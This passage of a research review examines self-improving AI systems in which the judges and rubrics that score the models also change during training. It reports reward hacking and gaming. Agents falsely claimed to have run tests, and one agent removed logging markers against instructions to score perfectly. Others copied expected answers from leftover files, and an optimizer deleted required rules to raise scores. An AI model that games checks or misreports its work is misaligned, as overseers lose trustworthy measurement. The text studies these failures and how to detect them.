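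*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. In its system, SCORE, one model alternates between two roles. As evaluator, it chooses criteria for judging reports on a given question, such as factual support or depth of analysis, and gives each a weight. As solver, it writes eight reports and receives the evaluator's scores as its reward.

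The evaluator's own reward measures how far the eight reports agree in their conclusions, on the theory that a good set of criteria leads to stable results. It doesn't depend on correctness, so the evaluator would earn just as much if all eight reports reached the same wrong conclusion. An outside model, GPT-5.2, limits this problem by adjusting the permitted criteria every five training steps.

On a benchmark of research reports, SCORE raised the overall score by 2.5 to 5.0 points over the untrained models in four combinations of model and agent program. DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scored within about half a point of SCORE in three combinations and 3.9 points lower in the fourth. SCORE had a clearer advantage in citations. In one combination, 66% of its citations were valid, compared with 31% after DPO and 36% before training.

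GPT-5.2 also graded this benchmark, so the final measurement was not independent of training. A model that had learned, through the permitted criteria, what GPT-5.2 tends to score highly would do well on the benchmark even if people did not find its reports better.

Freezing the solver exposed the weakness of the consistency reward. The evaluator, now learning alone, settled on superficial criteria that produced very similar reports rather than demanding ones such as careful citation, and valid citations fell sharply. Training both roles together worked better in this experiment, but Zhu and colleagues also found that training could collapse if the solver wrote ten reports per question instead of eight. They suggest that the more precise rewards made both roles change faster, so that each drifted further in response to the other. With only three reports per question, the reward hardly improved.

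### Rubrics that change at every training step

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a fixed rubric stops being informative once most answers satisfy it. They train two sets of add-on weights for one base model, one to answer medical questions and the other to write rubrics for those answers. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score. Both sets of weights change at each training step.

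The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely the rubric spreads the scores of different answers
- how varied its criteria are
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric prepared in advance
- how much an answer improves, measured by the reference rubric, after the model revises it to satisfy the new one

Without the last two parts as an anchor, the reward for spreading scores could favour trivial criteria. For example, a sensible rubric might give four answers scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which have a standard deviation of 0.22. A rubric based only on whether the answer uses bullet points might give 0, 0, 1 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible.

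Ding and colleagues tested this by removing the reference rubrics. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The two medical columns show the average share of available rubric points, and the FollowBench column shows how often the model satisfied every constraint in an instruction. All three kinds of rubric training began from the starting checkpoint, which had already been trained to imitate a larger model's answers.

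| Model | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Starting checkpoint | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Evolving rubrics with the anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Evolving rubrics without the anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without the anchor, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench Hard, which comes from the same collection as the training questions, but it ended below both the original model and the starting checkpoint on the other two benchmarks. A developer who looked only at HealthBench Hard would conclude that the anchor hardly matters.

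The fixed reference rubrics did about as badly on those two benchmarks, so outside criteria alone did not protect the model. In this experiment, protecting it required both the reference rubrics and a judge that adapted to the model. When another ablation froze the rubric writer at its starting point, the model did better than with fixed reference rubrics but worse than with the full method, which suggests that training the rubric writer helped.

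These results need replication, because the team ran each experiment only once. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so any of its biases that the model learned to exploit would also raise the final scores.

### Why training presses harder on a judge's flaws

The RQGM reduces all the verdicts on a writer to an acceptance rate, which helps it choose which of about 280 versions to develop or return. If a version's true acceptance rate is 40%, an estimate from 40 drafts has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. If a reviewer's slight preference for bullet points raised the rate by half a point, sampling error would usually hide the effect.

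Training can act on much smaller preferences. DeepSeekMath-V2, SCORE's solver and EvoRubrics all use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a judge scores four answers 0, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Scores of 0.800, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.804 give almost exactly the same advantages, differing only because of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A gap of 0.004, which may come entirely from the bullet points, therefore changes the model about as much as the gap between a failed answer and a perfect one.

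This gets worse as the model improves, because its answers to a question become more alike in quality. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) identifies these shrinking gaps as a source of weak or misleading training signals. A judge's random errors tend to cancel over many questions, but a consistent preference keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

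Over many training steps, a small effect then compounds into a large one. If 1% of a model's reports contained a persuasive but unsupported claim, and each training step raised the odds of such a claim by 10%, 54% of the reports would contain one after 50 steps and 99% after 100. Each step makes these claims more common, which gives the judge more occasions to reward them.

How the algorithm uses verdicts matters more than how many it gets. SCORE's solver writes 512 reports per step for 50 to 120 steps, or roughly 26,000 to 61,000 scored reports. That is about two to five times the RQGM's budget of 12,288 evaluations. But each score in training directly changes the probability of the words in that report, so training can reinforce habits that nobody could have put into an instruction. In a search, a habit has to arise from an edit and then help a whole version of the agent outperform its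 rivals.

A search can still exploit a large flaw in the reviewer quickly. For example, one new line of code could make the writer include an unsupported claim in every draft, and the search would keep that line if the reviewer scored such drafts higher. But a person can find and delete that line, whereas a habit learned in training is spread through the weights. Training methods usually limit the damage by penalising large departures from the original model. This slows the growth of a bad habit but also discourages useful changes. Studies of over-optimization show that a model's true quality can fall while the judge's score is still rising.

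### Where an outside standard remains

The table compares these experiments with the RQGM.

| Experiment | What the judge scores | When the judge changes | Outside standard during improvement | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQGM | Papers, proofs and code | Between epochs | Labelled examples, plus tests for code | Panels of AI judges for papers and proofs, tests for code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code, database queries and reports | As the metric loop finds better detectors | Ten reference items | Held-out tasks, with separate judges for reports |
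| Lin and colleagues | Office and banking tasks | When a fixed reviewer prefers a new evaluator | No labels | Official benchmark checks |
| Shao and colleagues | Proofs | In each training round | Expert grades, replaced by automatic labels in the last two rounds | Experts for contests, the system's own verifier for in-house problems |
| Zhu and colleagues | Research reports | At every training step | Limits set by GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |
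| Ding and colleagues | Medical answers | At every training step, through new rubrics | Reference rubrics | Benchmark rubrics, with the same judge model as in training |

Double Ratchet and EvoRubrics both did worse without an anchor, which supports the RQGM's use of one. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate system with a similar name, also keeps an anchor by adding new criteria to a base rubric that applies throughout training. Verify by Doing is the main exception. It improves without labels, but it runs for only three rounds and starts afresh on every task, which limits the harm a bad evaluator can do.

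The anchors differ in how well they match the work being judged. The RQGM's paper anchor uses papers written by humans, while DeepSeek's experts graded proofs written by a language model, and people could still label newer proofs until the last two rounds. Labeling new proofs costs more than reusing old conference decisions, but it can reveal mistakes that appear only after the generator has improved.

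Developers can also recover from a bad judge more easily in the RQGM than in systems that train a model's weights. After replacing the judge, the RQGM can test the old agents again. EvoRubrics changes its rubrics at every step, and by the time a bad rubric disappears, it has already affected the model's weights. Some training systems change the judge less often. EvoLM, which *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses as a baseline, alternates 50-step phases of training the model and its rubrics. But undoing a phase still means going back to a saved copy of the model and losing whatever it learned since.

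Independent final measurements are rare in this field, especially on tasks with no objective test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 25 self-improvement studies on open-ended or mixed tasks. In the final audit, one study used only human raters, four used only an AI judge, and fifteen combined several kinds of grader. The other five reported no audit beyond the tasks used for development. Among 45 studies of all kinds that claimed gains built up over successive rounds, only seven reported both development and audit scores for the same rounds, which would show whether the two had begun to diverge.

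## Evidence of gaming and drift

A judge can give higher scores to work that has not improved. The writer may have learned what that judge likes, the judge may share the writer's blind spots, or the software or labels behind the score may be wrong. The judge's standard can also drift from the ground truth. Researchers have found the first three problems in working systems, but some suspected causes of drift have not yet been measured.

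### Learning what one judge likes

Iacob and colleagues tested what happens when the reviewer never changes. They ran four versions of the RQGM's paper-writing search on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, each with the full budget of 12,288 evaluations. One version kept a single reviewer throughout, and the other three replaced theirs at checkpoints. One of those three had no adversarial pool, so its reviewers earned no credit for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. Another kept the old reviewer's scores after each replacement instead of erasing them.

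| Search | Drafts accepted by the search's own reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy on the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.1% ± 3.5 | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| Replacement, no pool | 89.5% ± 13.7 | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| Replacement and pool, no erasure | 90.0% ± 10.7 | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Fixed reviewer | 100.0% ± 1.7 | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

In the search with the fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the final writer's validation papers, even though it was only 78% accurate on human papers. A reviewer that accepts every paper can't be used to select better writers. The writer may also have improved, but no human reviewed the papers, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

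The acceptance rate in the other three searches was still about 90%, so replacing the reviewer did not make acceptance hard to get, though it did leave the search some rejections to learn from. The rates can't be used to rank the writers because each search used its own reviewer.

The accuracy figures are comparable because every search used the same anchor. Accuracy was 13 to 17 points higher with replacement than with the fixed reviewer. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although some of it may come from choosing reviewers for their scores on these same papers. The differences among the three searches with replacement are too small to interpret. The interval for the full method's 95.0% matches 19 correct verdicts out of 20, while the search without a pool got 52 out of 57. Best-belief, the RQGM's own cautious estimate, is 0.83 for 52 out of 57 and 0.79 for 19 out of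 20. The experiment therefore supports replacing judges, but it doesn't show that the pool or erasure makes them more accurate.

Without erasure, scores from retired reviewers piled up, replacements stopped, and the search kept returning to the same agents. The agent rankings before and after a replacement also had a correlation of at least 0.90, so a new reviewer had little influence on what the search did next.

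Gao, Schulman and Hilton had traced the full course of over-optimization in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized a language model's answers against a reward model, which is a model trained to predict people's preferences, and used a larger reward model as the ground truth. The first model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose, peaked and then fell. When the language model wrote many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the true gain followed

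true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a measurement with newer judges, drawn from months of running systems that rewrite an agent's instructions to raise its score. In one legal task, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each contract problem with a human reviewer's. The optimizer made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems.

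Wahi's experiment gives a before-and-after comparison rather than a curve, and most of its test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Unlike the RQGM experiment, though, it includes a measure of the work that doesn't depend on the judge's preferences. *DecoEvo*'s search over medical rubrics also showed the later decline, with an internal score that stayed high after the official score had begun to fall. An agent can also set out to deceive. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that convincing but unsound papers can fool AI reviewers.

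Rewording the judge's instructions did little to help. Wahi tried four revisions of a judge that rated code quality, including stricter definitions and limits on the score for known defects. Exact agreement with the reference scores started at 25 of 54 code repositories and ended at 23. A fifth revision, which made the judge explain its reasoning before giving a score, raised agreement to 28, but that is only three more than the original judge, in a single run. People had scored just 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated to their scores had scored the rest.

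Replacing the judge is more promising because tricks that work on one judge may fail on the next. Replacement only works if the next judge has different weaknesses.

### Sharing the writer's blind spots

A judge may see a flaw but misunderstand it. One of Wahi's judges rated a program's robustness at 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 1 because the program kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. In another program, the judge noticed code that silently discarded every error and praised it as defensive. Telling such a judge to read more carefully wouldn't help, because it had already found the relevant code.

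A writer that runs on the same model may make the same mistake, and the judge will then approve it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with programming problems. Each judge predicted whether a program would pass particular tests, and actually running the tests showed who was right. For each judge they calculated

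self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it wrongly passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with its own work and with work from other model families.

| Judge | Accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
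| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

The most accurate judge was also by far the most partial to its own programs. Its ratio is so high partly because it rarely made mistakes about other models' programs, which makes the denominator small. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failed programs and 0.5% of others' has a ratio of 20. A judge that wrongly passes 60% of both has a ratio of 1, which indicates no partiality, but it would be a much worse guide for a search.

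The ratio also doesn't show why a judge is lenient. GPT-5 may recognize and favor its own style, or it may misread a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging it. A search would reward the faulty program in both cases. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, on tasks with checkable answers, self-preference can persist even when the judge's own answer is worse.

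Open-ended questions have no tests to settle which answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Each of the twenty then chose between its own answer and another whose score was within 0.25 points. A choice counted only if the model made it again after the two answers swapped places. The bias is

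β = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a designated answer when both come from other models)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer less often than its baseline, 19.3% of the time against 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

Thirteen of the models could reliably tell a good answer from a clearly worse one. Six of these favored their own answers, four favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A model's bias had no clear relationship with the quality of its answers. Using AI scores to define "similar quality" is a weak point, although human experts agreed with that classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

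Self-preference persists in newer models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favored its own model, and on average a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did (95% interval, 1.18 to 1.26). Yang and colleagues matched answers for quality, but this study did not, so part of the gap could come from judges having unusual standards and writing answers that meet them. Still, none of these results supports the idea that stronger models are fairer judges.

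A panel dilutes self-preference. If one of eight judges boosts its own model by 1.22 positions, the model's average rank improves by only 0.15. That could still matter in a close contest, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, whose average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39 were 0.09 apart. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five model families on an instruction-following test, self-preference fell but did not disappear.

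Changing the question put to judges can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This cut the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by 31.5% on average, with more than half of the improvement coming from LongCat-Flash-Chat alone. Having judges reason before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explored reducing the bias through answer style and the data used in a model's later training.

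All the reviewers on the RQGM's final paper panel run on GPT-5.5, as do both systems' writers. A general bias toward that model's text should therefore help both systems, but the comparison would be distorted if one search had produced writers whose papers fit GPT-5.5's biases better.

The RQGM's remedy is the adversarial pool. With it, the search selected a reviewer that accepts about 30% of both AI-written and human papers, whereas the comparison system's reviewer is more lenient with AI-written ones. Equal acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer is fair, because nobody has checked how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance. The pool can make an overly lenient judge stricter, but without human grades it can't show how strict the judge should be.

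### Faulty scoring software and wrong labels

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an early case of an agent defeating its scoring system. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the search to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers that the agent's code wrote to its log when it used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to. This disabled the check without fixing the underlying problem. The archive keeps every version's code, so the researchers could trace the change.

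Wahi describes a more direct form of cheating, in which some agents copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. One agent passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite this way, but only 32 (68.1%) without access to the files. Across six suites, scores of 100% fell to between 35.3% and 88.9% when agents could not open such files.

An error in one of the 47 cases exposed the cheating. Its expected answer treated an ordinary period as a fatal violation of the contract rules. No honest agent would give that answer, so a perfect score was evidence of a leak. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite. This can reveal a leak even when nobody knows how it happened, but an agent that deliberately got the impossible case wrong would escape detection.

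A wrong label can do lasting damage without any cheating. Wahi's software converted human reviewers' comments into labels and marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain phrase was missing from the record. It therefore labeled as compliant a contract that lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to raise the score. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the judge had applied the label correctly.

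The RQGM is exposed to the same risk when it compares judges. If two reviewers differ by one verdict on 100 papers, one wrong label can determine which takes over. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they can push a series of replacements in the same direction.

In another case, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software couldn't read, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for every quality. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement, and a person later found the mistake. A constant score can have a lower average error than a biased judge. If experts give four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that gives 4, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.25 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by 0.5.

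Wahi's main remedy is to keep the optimizer away from the judge and the test results. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes a change, and a third reviews it, but none of them can run tests or edit the agent. A separate coordinator applies a change only if it passes fixed mechanical checks and the AI reviewer approves it, and keeps the change only if the share of training cases the agent passes does not fall.

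Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals by these checks over about 50 rounds. Three of the changes would have told the agent to read files or run commands. The AI reviewer had approved six others after reading but not testing them, and they then lowered the agent's score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The evidence that the remaining changes generalize is weak. On the largest suite, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this similarity unlikely to be a coincidence, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a gain of only two cases. The system also doesn't fully separate the proposer from the reviewer. After a rejection, the proposer can see the reviewer's objections and revise its change up to three times, so it may learn what this reviewer accepts rather than what works.

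Separation is only partial in the RQGM too. Its meta-agent can't edit the scoring program or see validation results, but it creates both the next writer and the next candidate judge, often with shared code. It could therefore give both a preference for the same kind of paper. The anchor would stop such a judge only if the preference made the judge less accurate on the human examples.

### Causes of drift that researchers have observed

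Repeated selection on a small anchor is one cause with direct evidence. If a reviewer is right about 80% of papers, its measured accuracy on 100 of them has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

The winner's curse would therefore make the best of ten such reviewers look about 86% accurate on average, if their errors were independent.

Wahi saw this happen with an even smaller set. A code judge tuned on 15 repositories matched 80% of their scores exactly, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the judge did equally well on the original 15 both times, it matched about 41% of the other 39. A model had labeled those 39, so some of the drop may come from differences between its scores and the human ones.

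Similar caution applies to the anchor scores of 91% to 95% in the RQGM's paper experiment, which are far above the roughly 66% expected of a second human committee. Scores this high suggest that luck, selection or decisions remembered from the model's training played a part, although an ideal reviewer could do better than a committee because it would not share the quirks of individual referees.

Judges have also failed on new work that differs from their anchor. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's error rates on papers written by humans did not hold for those written by Claude Code. In the RQGM's DeepSWE search, early code reviewers kept accepting nearly every patch, including failing ones, even as their anchor scores rose. Software tests exposed this failure, but an equally poor paper reviewer could remain in place for a whole epoch without anyone noticing.

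The effect of a weak or biased anchor is less certain. Iacob and colleagues warn that it would let judges drift, which is plausible because each replacement follows the anchor, but they did not repeat the search with a deliberately worse anchor. Double Ratchet and EvoRubrics showed that removing an anchor can do harm, but not how good an anchor has to be. A good anchor also has a drawback, as Iacob and colleagues point out, because it keeps judges close to the decisions it contains. A reviewer that recognized important work the conferences had missed would lose points for doing so.

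Unannounced updates to the model behind a frozen judge are another suspected but unmeasured cause of drift. To detect them, developers could rerun the judge on the same 100 papers at intervals. If they compared only the two accuracy figures and treated the tests as independent, accuracy would have to change by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing the verdicts paper by paper is more sensitive because it also reveals changes that cancel out in the accuracy figure. For example, if a judge starts accepting ten bad papers and ten good ones that it used to reject, it has become much more lenient, but its accuracy is the same.

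### What human spot checks can catch

Spot checks address the main gap in the anchor, since people read the work that the search is producing now. They don't require enough labels to score every writer. If a fraction p of the accepted drafts has a serious flaw that a reader would recognize, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen drafts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of accepted drafts contain invented results, checking 30 drafts gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance requires checking 59 drafts if the rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. A clean sample of 30 is therefore only modest reassurance, because almost a tenth of accepted drafts could still contain invented results. The readers also need the code and logs.

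The work is manageable for a search like the RQGM's. Reading 30 accepted drafts at each of the last four checkpoints and 30 more at the end, at two hours per draft, would take 300 hours. Refereeing every new draft in a full search would take about 12,000. Checking the code would take longer than reading the drafts, but the early checkpoints come after only a few evaluations and don't need this effort.

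Developers can use the human-graded drafts to extend the anchor or to test the search independently. If they add the drafts to the anchor, future judges have to recognize the flaws that people found, including flaws that no human-written paper contains. But the drafts then influence the search and can no longer test it independently, so a final measurement needs another sample, with grades that neither the meta-agent nor the judges have used.
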